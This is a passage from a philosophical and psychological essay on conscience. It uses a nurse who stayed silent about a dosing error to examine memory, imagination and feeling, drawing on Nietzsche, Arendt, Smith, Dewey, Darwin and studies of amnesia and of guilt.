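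Later in the same essay, Nietzsche denies that punishment creates guilt. He observes that it mostly makes people harder and more cautious. He believes that for most of history, people who were punished thought that something had gone unexpectedly wrong, not that they should not have done what they did. By V. A. Rodgers's distinction, this reaction was not a matter of conscience. Nietzsche traces the *bad* conscience instead to the move into settled societies, where people could no longer vent their aggression on others and so turned it on themselves.

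Nietzsche offers little evidence for the order of events, so as history this is mostly guesswork. Many children also learn to keep promises without anything like torture. More usefully, he separates remembering an event from remaining committed. If the nurse forgot last year's shift entirely but kept her resolution never to stay silent about a dose, she would lose the part of her conscience that depends on remembering that night, but she might behave just as well as before.

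### Arendt and Ratzinger

On Hannah Arendt's account, the nurse has to think about what she did. In lectures from 1965 and 1966, published as *Some Questions of Moral Philosophy*, Arendt says that the greatest evildoers are people who don't remember, because they have never given any thought to what they did, and "without remembrance, nothing can hold them back". She starts from Socrates' description of thinking as a conversation with oneself. A person who thinks this way has to live with whoever she has become by acting, and hardly anyone would want to live with a murderer. If she never has this conversation, she doesn't have that to fear, and she can count on soon forgetting whatever she does.

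Remembering in Arendt's sense therefore requires more than being able to answer questions about the past. Arendt had reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She noticed that he remembered the turning points of his own career fairly well and those of the extermination rather badly. Likewise, the nurse would not be remembering last year's shift in Arendt's sense if she could describe it accurately whenever somebody asked but turned her mind to something else every time she thought of it herself.

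Eichmann has since become a difficult case for Arendt's view. The historian Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on his writings and recorded conversations from his years of hiding in Argentina, where he went over what he had done at great length and with pride. Arendt could reply that repeating slogans to admirers is not thinking. But if she counted only reflection that holds a person back, her claim would be true by definition and explain nothing. It is safer to read her as saying that people who never go over their acts lack one important restraint. This reading allows that other people may go over their acts and approve of them.

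Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, described moral principles in terms of memory. In a 1991 text quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that human beings have within them "something like an original memory of the good and the true". In his view, conscience is a capacity to recall this memory, and a person can hear its echo unless he is "turned in on himself". Ratzinger proposed replacing the medieval word "synderesis" with *anamnesis*, Plato's word for recollection. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy about a square until the boy recognises a geometrical truth that nobody has told him. Ratzinger thought that people recognise goodness in a similar way.

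He concludes from this that a person must follow a mistaken conscience but may be to blame for how she came by it, a view he shares with Aquinas. For him, the fault lies in ignoring what she once recognised. His account has a similar weakness to Aquinas's, since the nurse whose training taught her never to question seniors may never have had anything to ignore.

Ratzinger doesn't mean memory in the psychologist's sense, since on his account the person never learned what she now recalls. His view does fit the way moral conviction often feels more like recognition than discovery. But this feeling cannot show that the principles are innate. People rarely remember learning the rules they absorbed as small children, so these rules would also feel like something they had always known.

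### What people with amnesia can still judge

Psychologists can study the loss of episodic memory more easily than the loss of the other kinds. Episodic memory depends heavily on the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of both hippocampi from Henry Molaison, known for decades as H. M., to try to stop his epileptic seizures. Afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of events. A review of such cases, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, quotes Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for much of his life. She described him as altruistic and courteous, with "high moral standards with respect to right and wrong in his personal conduct". When she asked him about his surgeon, he said he was glad that what the surgeon learned from him had helped other people.

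K. C., a Canadian man, lost even more of his past in a motorcycle accident. He could not recall a single event from his life or imagine one in his future, yet his moral decision-making seemed largely normal. But both men grew up with intact memory and acquired their moral standards before the damage. Their cases suggest that a person can keep moral standards without being able to recall events, but don't show whether anyone could acquire them without that ability.

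McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested the question more formally in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, recruiting five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after an autoimmune inflammation of the brain and eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. The patients' memory was poor but not absent. When describing past events, they gave an average of 33 episodic details, compared with 51 in a healthy group.

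Each man read 50 short scenarios and said whether he would do the proposed act. Eighteen scenarios involved no moral choice, such as one about which path to take with a turnip harvester. Eleven posed fairly impersonal moral choices, such as whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet, and eight described plainly selfish acts, such as leaving an injured hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats. The remaining thirteen were hard cases. In one, a submarine has too little oxygen for everyone, and the captain can save his crew only by shooting a sailor who is already dying.

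On the first 37 scenarios, the patients answered much as the healthy men did, so they could evidently follow the stories. On the thirteen hard cases, the patients accepted the harmful act 34% of the time, compared with 65% for the healthy men. Philosophers call the choice to kill one person to save several "utilitarian", because it aims at the best total outcome, and the refusal "deontological", because it follows a rule against harming anyone. Damage to the hippocampus made the patients more deontological. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain with close links to the hippocampus, tend to be more utilitarian. Six such patients from an earlier study accepted the harmful act 70.5% of the time, although that is not much above the 65% of McCormick's healthy men.

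The healthy men said they recoiled from killing, pictured the scene in detail, and then considered how many people would live. Most of the patients said they went by gut feeling and did not picture the hard cases any more vividly than the rest. McCormick and colleagues conclude that the patients could not visualise the consequences well enough to weigh them against their revulsion. The patients also sweated more, which is a sign of emotional arousal, but they did so in every type of scenario, including the turnip harvest, so this measurement doesn't show a special reaction to harming people.

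Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*. They started from the premise that healthy people reject the harmful option more often when they vividly imagine themselves in a dilemma than when they consider it from a distance. If this shift came from episodic thought, people without episodic thought should not show it. But people with hippocampal damage who had trouble both recalling their past and imagining their future still made moral judgements and showed the shift.

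Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the teams measured different things. McCormick and colleagues counted how often patients accepted harm, while Craver and colleagues looked at how much patients' answers changed with the way they imagined the dilemma. The same patient could accept harm less often than other people and still be swayed by a vivid description.

In *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021) asked people with amnesia and healthy people to judge harmful acts in hard cases, wording the moral question personally in one condition and abstractly in the other. They expected the patients to differ from the healthy group only when the wording was personal. But the wording made no difference to either group. The patients were less willing than the healthy participants to accept harm for a greater good, and they rated the acts as more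 emotionally intense. The one exception was a patient whose damage extended into the amygdala on both sides of the brain, a structure important for emotion.

This supports McCormick's main result, but it is also a reason not to rely much on the effect of wording, which did not appear even in healthy people. The exception suggests another reason why studies of amnesia conflict. If a patient's damage extends beyond the hippocampus, it may weaken the revulsion that would otherwise have dominated the answer. With groups this small, one or two such patients could change the average. McCormick and colleagues had checked that their patients' amygdalae were of normal size.

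People who lose much of their episodic memory can therefore still make moral judgements, but the loss seems to shift those judgements. McCormick's and Verfaellie's teams both attribute the shift to trouble imagining outcomes rather than to the loss of any particular memory. None of these experiments asked people to judge their own past acts. A reader of the submarine dilemma has all the relevant facts on the screen, and no event from his own past would help him answer. In another experiment, described in the review of lesion studies, people learned that somebody had done something wrong. Patients with hippocampal damage changed their opinion of that person's character even more than healthy people did, but they too were judging someone else, using information the researchers supplied.

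The network model predicts that a nurse who forgets last year's shift could still see that today's error calls for action, but would feel no remorse about the error she made then. The evidence fits the first prediction, but none of these studies tested the second. To find out what amnesia does to the backward-looking conscience, researchers would have to tell patients about real wrongs they had committed and forgotten, and compare their reactions with those of people who remember similar acts. That would be hard to do decently, and a patient with severe amnesia might soon forget the conversation.

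### Do people forget their own misdeeds?

People with healthy brains might lose the same memories because of pride. In an aphorism in *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche describes a man who remembers doing something, is too proud to believe he could have done it, and eventually forgets it.

Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino (2016) used the term "unethical amnesia" for the way people's memories of their own unethical acts become less clear over time. In *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, they reported nine studies with 2,109 participants. They argued that dishonest acts distress people who think of themselves as moral, and that people reduce the distress by letting the memories blur. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Unethical Actions Fade Faster* describes one study in which 279 students guessed the results of 20 rolls of a virtual die and won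 money for correct guesses. Some had to enter each guess before the roll, while others reported afterwards how well they had done, so they could cheat. Those who could cheat felt worse about themselves right after the game. Two days later they felt as moral as the others, but they described their memories of the game as less clear, vivid and detailed.

This design has a weakness, because the students who could not cheat had to commit to a guess 20 times, which may have given them more to remember regardless of conscience. In the other study, 220 people played the die game and then had a chance to cheat at word puzzles for a bonus. Those who remembered the game less well were more likely to cheat again. Kouchaki and Gino inferred that forgetting helps people repeat their offences, as Arendt would have expected. But people who care little about cheating might also pay less attention to it.

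Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018), in *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions*, objected that Kouchaki and Gino had confused how vivid a memory feels with how accurate it is. People can vividly remember things that never happened, and a dim memory can still be accurate. Amnesia means a loss of information, but in eight of their nine studies Kouchaki and Gino asked participants only how their memories felt.

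The remaining study tested how accurately 88 participants remembered a story about a student who takes a cheat sheet into a chemistry exam. They read the story and imagined being the student, who in one version uses the sheet and feels guilty, and in the other resists and feels proud. A week later, they judged 18 statements about the story true or false. Those who had imagined resisting got 15.23 right on average, and those who had imagined cheating got 14.37. The difference was only just statistically significant.

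Stanley and colleagues repeated this study with 228 people and the same materials. The people who imagined cheating did slightly better, with 13.15 correct answers against 12.52, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In a second attempt with 232 people, the averages were almost identical. A third, with 228 people, used a new story about a driver who dents a parked car and either leaves a note or drives off, and again the scores did not differ reliably. The effect also did not appear when the researchers looked only at people who found the story easy to imagine and thought the act clearly wrong.

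These results undermine the claim about accuracy, but only for imagined acts. A separate result casts doubt on the claim about vividness. FORRT's *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a second failed replication, in 2024, by a project that repeated many online experiments. The project tested 584 people, compared with 258 in the original study. That original must have been one of the eight studies about how memories feel, because the accuracy study was much smaller.

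Some of the data are also in question. According to The Harvard Crimson, Harvard Business School concluded after an 18-month investigation that Gino had committed academic misconduct, and she later lost her tenure. She has sued the university, and Poets & Quants' *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025) reports that she denies wrongdoing. The blog Data Colada, which first made the allegations public, accused her over four papers, not including this one. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators explain who handled their data, Kouchaki states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for three of the nine studies, and that Kouchaki herself never had the raw data for them. Gino was not involved in collecting the data for the other six, which include the accuracy study.

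Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval (2020) provide better evidence for a narrower claim in *Unethical amnesia responds more to instrumental than to hedonic motives*. They ran large online experiments with a "mind game", in which only the player knows whether he is reporting the truth, so researchers can detect lying across a group but not in any individual. The wish to keep a good opinion of oneself was not enough to make people forget that they had lied. They forgot more when forgetting gave them an excuse to avoid behaving responsibly later. In another die game, 230 players showed no sign of unethical amnesia after two days, although those who had lied made more errors about the event than those who had been honest.

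People may also remember an act but get its details wrong in their own favour. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020) found that people who had divided money with a stranger tended to recall giving more than they had, mainly when they had given less than they themselves considered fair. The paper leaves open whether they stored the selfish choice poorly or stored it well and then avoided thinking about it, which makes a memory harder to retrieve later. The second possibility resembles what Arendt feared, because the person would lose the memory by declining to go over it.

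People seem to recall their good deeds more often than their bad ones. *Morality across time* (2026) cites work by Dorthe Berntsen and colleagues, who prompted people with single words and found that about a quarter of the memories they reported had moral content. The share rose above half when the prompts asked for more personally important memories. With every kind of prompt, most of the moral memories were of doing the right thing, such as returning a wallet found on a bus. This doesn't show that people had forgotten their wrongdoing, since they may have done less of it or preferred not to tell a researcher about it.

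People often remember serious wrongs differently. Stanley and colleagues cite interviews with 105 convicted criminals, about half of whom had repeated, intrusive memories of their crimes, typically vivid and full of sensory detail. In another study they cite, 50 convicted murderers described their killings more vividly than happy events in their lives. Prisoners have unusual reasons to keep thinking about what they did, so offenders who were never caught may be less troubled by such memories. Still, these findings are hard to reconcile with any general rule that people's memories of their own wrongdoing fade faster than their other memories.

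The nurse's silence falls somewhere between a die game and a killing. She has the kind of motive to forget that Galeotti and colleagues identified, because if she forgot how last year's error ended, she could tell herself today that somebody else always catches such things. They suggest making such forgetting harder. If she had filed an incident report last year that recorded her own part in the error, she would find that excuse harder to believe.

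## Imagination: how conscience sees other people and future acts

The nurse could learn what she did last year from an incident report, but she has to imagine three other things, each in a different way. To see how her silence would have looked to somebody who knew all the facts, she has to imagine such an onlooker. To understand what the patient went through, she has to put herself in the patient's place. To decide whether to keep quiet again, she has to imagine the consequences of something she hasn't yet done.

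A person can be good at one of these kinds of imagining and bad at another. A politician may know how a decision will look to onlookers but have little idea what it will be like for the people it affects. Philosophers have also tended to concentrate on one kind: Adam Smith on the onlooker, Hannah Arendt on other people's standpoints, and the American pragmatist John Dewey on acts not yet done.

### Smith's impartial spectator

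In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith begins with how people judge one another. They imagine themselves in the other person's situation and notice whether they can share his feelings and motives. A woman approves of a man's anger if she thinks she would be just as angry in his place, and disapproves if she can't imagine getting so angry over so little.

Smith thinks people learn to judge themselves by reversing this procedure. Someone who grew up alone would have no more idea of the beauty or ugliness of his own mind than of his own face, because he would have no mirror. In company, he finds a mirror in other people's expressions, which show him whether they approve. He has been criticising them and discovers that they criticise him just as freely. He becomes anxious to know whether he deserves it, so he tries to see his own conduct as if it were somebody else's.

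When Smith examines his own conduct, he says, he divides himself into two persons. One is the judge, who takes the position of a fair and impartial spectator, and the other is the person being judged. The judge approves if he can enter into that person's motives and condemns if he can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the spectator's verdict is itself a feeling of approval or disapproval, so he is not a neutral observer. It also mentions a precedent in Epicurus, whose imagined witness was a philosopher one admired.

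Smith argues that the spectator becomes more than a mental copy of the neighbours because people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. They want to have the qualities they admire in others, and mistaken praise doesn't give them those qualities. A woman who wears make-up, he suggests, can take little pleasure in compliments on her complexion. People therefore begin to ask how others would regard them if those others knew everything. Someone whose crime nobody will ever discover still feels ashamed, because he imagines the contempt others would feel if they knew about it. If the nurse's colleagues praised her last year for coping with such a busy night, their praise could not have comforted her much, because she knew something about that night that they didn't.

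Smith describes the result as two courts. Actual people, "the man without", judge a person first, and she can then appeal to "the man within", who knows what she did and why. But Smith admits that the inner judge may falter when everyone else condemns her. His example is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom a court in Toulouse put to death for murdering his son. When a monk urged him to confess, Calas asked whether the monk himself could believe he was guilty. Smith thinks only religion can console a person in that position.

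He also noticed that the less sure people are of their own opinion, the more they depend on the opinions of others. The two greatest mathematicians he had known never seemed uneasy when the public neglected their work. Racine was so upset by the cool reception of his tragedy *Phèdre* that he resolved to write no more for the stage. The nurse can be sure about the dose, as the mathematicians were about their work, because she can check the figures. She is less sure whether she raised the matter tactfully, so a colleague's frown may trouble her for days.

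The spectator has the advantage over real onlookers of knowing the facts and having no stake in the outcome, but this doesn't help with a prejudice that everybody shares. The nurse who trained on a ward where juniors never questioned their seniors learned to see herself as the staff there would see her. Her imagined spectator could know exactly what she saw on the chart, have nothing to gain either way, and still approve of her silence.

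### Arendt on visiting other standpoints

The spectator is looking at the nurse, but the nurse also has to consider the patient to see what is wrong with her own silence. Smith says that people feel pity when they see somebody's misery or are made to imagine it vividly, so for him imagination can partly take the place of being there.

Arendt gave other people's standpoints a larger part in judgement. In lectures on Kant's political philosophy in 1970, she took up his idea of an "enlarged mentality" from the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant was trying to explain how people judge beauty. Someone who calls a rose beautiful can't prove it from a rule, yet she expects others to agree and doesn't think she is merely reporting a private liking. Kant suggested that she compares her judgement with those others might make, by imagining herself in their place and setting aside whatever is peculiar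 to her own position. Arendt thought that people judge political and moral matters in much the same way when no rule settles the case.

*Enlarged Thought in Arendt and Kant* (Champlin, 2016) quotes a passage from Arendt's lectures in which she says that a person's thinking becomes more general as they learn to move "from standpoint to standpoint". Arendt contrasts this with the generality of a concept such as "house", which covers every house by leaving out what makes each one different. A general standpoint instead depends on the particular conditions of all the standpoints a person has passed through to reach it.

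Arendt meant that one should think for oneself while imagining being in another person's position, without adopting that person's opinions or trying to feel exactly what they feel. In her earlier lectures on moral philosophy, she imagines looking at a slum dwelling and asking how she would feel if she had to live there. Her verdict may well differ from the residents', since years of hopelessness may have dulled their outrage.

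Arendt's readers disagree about what this procedure is for. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib, quoted in an essay in the journal transversal, reads it as a way of finding out what people could agree on in public. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Courage of Judgment* (2013) argues that interpreters have paid too much attention to the visiting and too little to Arendt's other figure, the judge. On this reading, a person reaches the general standpoint by being impartial, as in a tribunal, rather than by empathising with each party's circumstances. If that is right, Arendt is closer to Smith than her talk of visiting suggests. But the judge still has to learn what each party stands to lose, and visiting seems a good way to do it.

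Suppose the nurse imagines how each person affected by today's chart would see her choice to speak up or keep quiet. The patient is asleep and has no opinion about the dose, but his safety depends on whether the people handling his drugs speak to one another. Her senior colleague is tired and will hate being corrected, but would presumably be much more upset to learn tomorrow that the nurse had noticed and said nothing. The patient's daughter would not understand why embarrassment mattered at all. The nurse isn't taking a vote, so if three colleagues would rather she kept quiet, she learns something about the ward but very little about what she owes the patient.

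The weakness of this method is that the nurse only imagines other people's views. If any correction mortifies her, she may assume that everyone else feels the same, and so overestimate how much she would hurt her colleague. Kant's wording makes this worse, because he asks for the *possible* judgements of others instead of their actual ones. If she has time, she would often do better to ask the people concerned.

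### Dewey's dramatic rehearsal

After seeing her situation from several sides, the nurse still has to choose what to do. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey calls deliberation a "dramatic rehearsal", in imagination, of competing lines of action.

Dewey thinks people do most things by habit. They begin to deliberate when their habits and impulses conflict and they can't simply carry on. The nurse has a habit of checking doses and a habit of deferring to senior staff, and with this chart in front of her she can't follow both. She tries out each tendency in turn, imagining where it would lead. Doing this in thought has the great advantage that she can take back a choice, such as staying silent, that she couldn't undo in reality.

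Dewey thought that a person rehearsing an act in imagination learns what it is like from her present reactions to the scene, as one course attracts her and another repels her. She stops deliberating when she finds a course that unites her competing tendencies well enough for her to act. So in Dewey's view she starts with too many preferences and chooses by finding a way to unite them, rather than by creating a preference where there was none. He was criticising the utilitarian picture of a person who adds up future pleasures and pains and picks the option with the best total. He thought nobody can work out such sums, because the future is too uncertain.

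The nurse first imagines saying nothing. The drug goes in, the patient's breathing slows, and she is standing where she stood last year. She recoils and imagines calling out across the bed instead. Her colleague snaps that the dose is fine, the patient wakes up frightened, and the drug goes in anyway. Ringing the pharmacist would be safe, but she imagines the phone ringing unanswered while her colleague draws up the syringe. Then it occurs to her to ask, "Could we check this one together?" She imagines her colleague looking at the chart again and seeing the decimal point.

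The conclusion of Aquinas's practical syllogism was that she must not keep quiet, and any of the last three options would satisfy it. Rehearsal helped her choose among them, and she thought of the best one, which wasn't on her original list, while rehearsing. But her standards didn't come from rehearsal, since she recoiled from the first scene because she already cared about the patient.

### Is imagining the future a use of memory?

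The nurse seems to have built this rehearsal from memories of last year's patient, her colleague's voice and the layout of the ward. In 2007 the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed the "constructive episodic simulation hypothesis", which holds that people generally imagine the future this way, by recombining details of remembered events into events that have not happened. Episodic simulation is psychologists' term for imagining a specific possible event in detail. Schacter and Addis also thought that this flexibility helps to explain memory errors, because a system that can easily recombine details can also combine them wrongly.

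*Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults’ episodic simulation* (2023) summarises three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. Largely the same brain regions are active when people remember the past and imagine the future, including the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex. Damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, tends to impair both abilities. Older adults also give fewer details of particular events and more general knowledge than younger adults, whether they are describing the past or the future.

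The evidence from brain damage seems the most persuasive, because remembering the past and imagining the future could use the same brain regions and still be quite different abilities. K. C., who had lost both, fits the hypothesis particularly well. But people may not imagine the future from episodic memory alone. The nurse knows what an overdose does to breathing partly because she studied it, and she could have pictured an overdose without ever having witnessed one.

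If the hypothesis is right, memory and imagination are linked in the network model because imagination depends on memory for its material. A nurse who lost her memory of particular events should then also find it harder to rehearse what she might do next.

### Does imagining help make people more willing to give it?

If rehearsal matters to conscience, it should change what people are prepared to do. Gaesser and Schacter (2014), in *Episodic simulation and episodic memory can increase intentions to help others*, tested this in three experiments. Participants read about strangers in difficulty, then imagined a specific event in which they helped the person, remembered a time when they had helped someone in a similar situation, or did a comparison task. They said they were more willing to help after imagining or remembering than after the comparison tasks. Listing ways somebody could help the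 person did not have this effect.

The main difference in *Moral imagination* (Gaesser, Keeler and Young, 2018) was very large, at *d* = 1.32. Here *d* is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much scores vary, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. But the estimate of 1.32 came from only 15 people, so the true effect could easily have been half that size.

A later study, *A role for the medial temporal lobe subsystem in guiding prosociality* (Gaesser, Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues, 2019), found smaller effects. Eighteen people in a brain scanner read 40 short stories, such as one about somebody harassing a subway passenger. After each story, they had a minute for one of four tasks: imagining helping, remembering helping in a similar case, thinking about what kind of publication the story came from, or picturing website comments suggesting how the person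 could be helped. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their willingness to help at 5.44 after imagining and 5.50 after remembering, compared with an average of 4.53 for the other two tasks (*d* = 0.51). Remembering a good deed worked about as well as imagining one, as one would expect if people use the same mental processes for both.

People were more willing to help when scans showed less activity in their hippocampus during the imagining and remembering tasks, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that lower activity meant the scene was easier to construct, and participants did report more willingness when they found the task easier. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result.

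In a second experiment, they used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region that people use to work out what others are thinking. The 19 participants were still more willing to help after imagining doing so (5.59 against 4.38, *d* = 0.77), and the disruption made no detectable difference to willingness, though such a small study could have missed a modest one. The result tentatively suggests that picturing a scene and considering somebody's thoughts are partly separate, as do the three experiments in *Moral imagination*. In those, participants imagined helping either in a place they knew, such as a museum they had visited, or in one they didn't, such as an unseen part of the Grand Canyon. In the first experiment, with 30 people, average willingness was 5.41 for familiar places, 4.55 for unfamiliar ones and 3.87 after a comparison task. Familiar places made the scene more vivid, and vividness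 accounted for much of the difference even when the researchers controlled for how much participants had considered the other person's thoughts and feelings.

People can say they would help without giving anything up, so in their third experiment Gaesser and colleagues let 100 participants donate part of a $1.50 bonus to charities that help people in similar trouble. On average, participants offered about 99 cents after imagining help in a familiar place, 88 cents after imagining it in an unfamiliar one, and 70 cents after the comparison task. These differences were proportionally smaller than the differences in stated willingness. People who imagined the scene more vividly said they were more willing to help, but they did not give more money.

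In *Moral psychology from the lab to the wild*, O’Connor, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the test more realistic with an online registry of 40 items that Boston charities had asked for. Participants imagined using an item to help somebody, for example holding an umbrella over an elderly person carrying groceries in the rain. They later received $20 and could either keep it or spend 50 cents on each item they wanted to donate. The 30 students donated an average of 5.47 of the ten items they had imagined using, 4.63 of the ten they had only read about in a story, and 3.73 of the ten for which they had designed an imaginary advertisement. Thinking hard about an object was evidently not enough to increase donations. A second study with 30 students again found that imagining increased donations, but this time the advantage of familiar places was too small to be statistically reliable. In both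 studies, a participant's stated willingness to help in a given story did not reliably predict whether they would donate the matching item. O’Connor and colleagues warn against reading too much into such small samples.

Imagining helping someone probably makes people somewhat more willing to help, at least within the same session. However, most of these experiments come from a few closely linked laboratories, and participants who have just spent a minute picturing themselves as helpful may feel awkward about declining to help.

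The effect may also have little to do with conscience. In Boston College's *Why we help*, the psychologist Liane Young, one of the researchers, explains that people who vividly imagine helping think they are more likely to do it. They may be using vividness as a clue to how likely an event is. If so, the nurse who rehearses speaking up will find it easier to believe that she will speak, but she won't be any more convinced that she should. That could still be useful to someone who lost her nerve last year. But by the same reasoning, if she vividly imagined walking on to the next bed, she might come to expect that instead.

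### Nearness, excuses and verdicts without imagination

The experiments also illustrate a common complaint about imagination, that it favours whatever is close and easy to picture. Participants were more willing to help a stranger who had lost her keys in a museum they had visited than in an unknown town, although she needed help just as much in both places.

Smith knew about this bias. He remarks that, from where he sat writing, a landscape of woods and distant mountains seemed to take up less space than the room he was in. He then supposes that an earthquake swallows the whole of China. A humane man in Europe would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and sleep soundly that night, though he wouldn't sleep at all if he expected to lose his little finger the next day.

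The bias may well lead the nurse to stay silent. Her colleague is standing in front of her, and she can easily picture their embarrassment. The harm to the patient is harder to picture, because the patient is mostly hidden under a blanket and the harm is still an hour away.

Smith replies that people correct for moral distance as they correct for physical distance, by moving in imagination to another position. The nurse should imagine how the matter looks to a third person with no connection to her colleague or the patient. This helps, but the correction also depends on knowledge. A man at a window allows for the distance of the mountains because he knows how big mountains are. Similarly, the nurse has to know that a tenfold overdose may do lasting harm, while embarrassment passes.

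Smith expected people's feelings to remain unequal even after the correction. But the man who sleeps through the ruin of China would still be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those lives to save his finger. Smith thought the man's benevolence was too feeble to restrain him, and that conscience did so by reminding him that he is only one of the multitude. Smith also thought it absurd to grieve constantly over distant misfortunes that one can do nothing about. Far fewer misfortunes fit that description today, since a reader in Edinburgh can send money to earthquake victims in a minute or two.

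A person can also use imagination to prepare excuses. As the nurse rehearses, she may picture the pharmacist catching the error, or her colleague noticing it at the last moment, and these scenes can be as vivid as the ones in which the patient stops breathing. Dewey would say that she is deliberating badly, because she has already decided to avoid a quarrel and foresees only what suits that decision. In good deliberation, what she foresees can change what she wants. This describes the fault fairly, but it doesn't help her much to notice it. Arendt's method may help more, because if the nurse considers the excuse from the standpoint of the patient's daughter, she will probably notice how weak it sounds.

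Smith was less confident that people could judge their own acts fairly. He thought passion distorts their view of an act when they are about to do it, and that afterwards they avoid examining it because it is so unpleasant to think badly of oneself. His remedy is general rules, which people form by observing what they approve and condemn in others. A nurse who has often thought badly of colleagues for failing to question a doubtful dose has formed a rule against it before she has any motive to do the same.

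But if she has such a rule, she may not need imagination. Many experienced nurses who saw that decimal point would rightly say "Stop" at once, without consulting a spectator or rehearsing anything. Smith suggests that habit has made the change of position so easy that people scarcely notice it. That may sometimes be true, but nobody could refute the claim if its defenders used it to explain every quick verdict. Dewey's answer is simpler, because he thinks people deliberate only when habit fails them. Imagination may have helped the nurse form the habit years ago, and she will need it again when two habits conflict.

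The amnesia studies fit this answer reasonably well. McCormick's patients, who had trouble picturing scenes, differed from healthy men mainly on the hard cases. A hospital can also reduce how much its staff have to imagine. If everybody on the ward knows that any nurse may stop any drug for a second check, a nurse doesn't have to picture her colleague's reaction before speaking up.

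## Feeling: how remorse arises and moves a person to act

Even on a ward where any nurse may stop any drug, the nurse has to care enough to say something. She might remember last year's patient, picture today's patient in trouble, conclude that she must speak, and still walk on to the next bed without much discomfort. Aquinas allowed for this when he described the judgement of conscience as only knowledge. David Hume went further, saying that reason is "wholly inactive" and so can never be the source of "so active a principle as conscience" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On Hume's view, a verdict that stirs no feeling in the nurse will not get her to act.

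Some evidence for this comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Mackenzie, in *Emotions, Reflection and Moral Agency*, cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work with such patients, whose reasoning seemed intact but whose emotional responses did not. They made very poor decisions, and the younger ones were morally incompetent. But an injury that dulls emotion may also harm other abilities that people need to make decisions, such as foresight.

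Mackenzie doesn't conclude that people should simply trust their feelings. Something as trivial as finding a coin can make people more willing to help, and the nurse's fear of her colleague, which is also a feeling, moves her to keep quiet. Hume and Adam Smith both thought that people have to correct their sentiments by reflection.

### Is the feeling part of conscience?

For the philosopher Peter Fuss, conscience consists of self-directed feelings. When the nurse feels sick about last year's silence, that feeling is her conscience, and she learns from it that she has broken her own standards. C. D. Broad holds that conscience causes such feelings, so the nurse feels sick because she finds her silence wrong. Freud's superego, which punishes a person with guilt, fits Broad's view better than Fuss's.

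The two views differ on how to explain a person who has only the verdict or only the feeling. Suppose the nurse judges that her silence was wrong but feels nothing. Broad can say that her verdict came from her conscience but didn't have its usual effect, whereas Fuss has to say that she has no conscience about the matter. Fuss can more easily explain the wife in McLeod's example, who still feels guilty about not cooking dinner. Broad would have to trace her guilt to a verdict she no longer accepts, or deny that it comes from her conscience.

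In the network model, judgement and feeling are both parts of conscience, so its defenders can describe either case as one part working without the other. But they then have to explain how the two normally work together.

### Guilt, shame and regret

The nurse could feel guilt, shame or regret about last year. If she feels guilt, she dwells on what she failed to do and wants to put it right, perhaps by telling the patient's family the truth. If she feels shame, she dwells on what other people would think of her as a nurse, and would rather nobody mentioned that night. She could feel regret without being at fault. A nurse who gave an overdose because of a misprinted chart would wish it had never happened but have nothing to reproach herself for.

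Guilt seems to be more useful than shame. *Childhood Disorder*, a review of research on both feelings in young people, describes a study in which 1,099 people, 729 of them children or adolescents, answered questionnaires about their emotions. Those more prone to guilt were less aggressive and handled anger more constructively, for example by talking a problem over without hostility. Proneness to shame was associated with worse responses to anger. However, the participants were describing themselves, and someone who likes to appear considerate may claim both to feel guilty easily and to keep her temper.

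Tang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *The association between guilt and prosocial behavior*, pooled 92 samples with a total of 17,248 participants. People prone to guilt tended to be more helpful, especially in compensating others. When researchers made people feel guilty, the effect on helpfulness was small, but larger when participants could help the person they had wronged. Vaish (2018) describes an experiment in which students who believed they had done someone great harm were more likely to help that person afterwards than students who believed they had done only minor harm.

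This is a problem for the nurse, because the person she wronged is last year's patient. Her guilt gives her a motive to make amends to that patient, but perhaps only a weak one to protect a stranger a year later. She has to turn her guilt about one night into a resolution that applies to other nights.

### Darwin's swallow

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin tried to explain where remorse comes from and how it leads a person to resolve to act differently. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if its intellect became about as well developed as a human's. By social instincts he meant enjoying the company of one's group, sympathising with its members and being ready to help them. Once the animal could speak, it would learn what the others expected of it, and habit would strengthen its obedience.

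Darwin's main puzzle was why anyone regrets following one natural impulse instead of another. His answer was that the social instincts last longer than impulses such as hunger, lust and fear for one's own life. He rejected the explanation that the social instincts are stronger, because these other impulses plainly overpower them.

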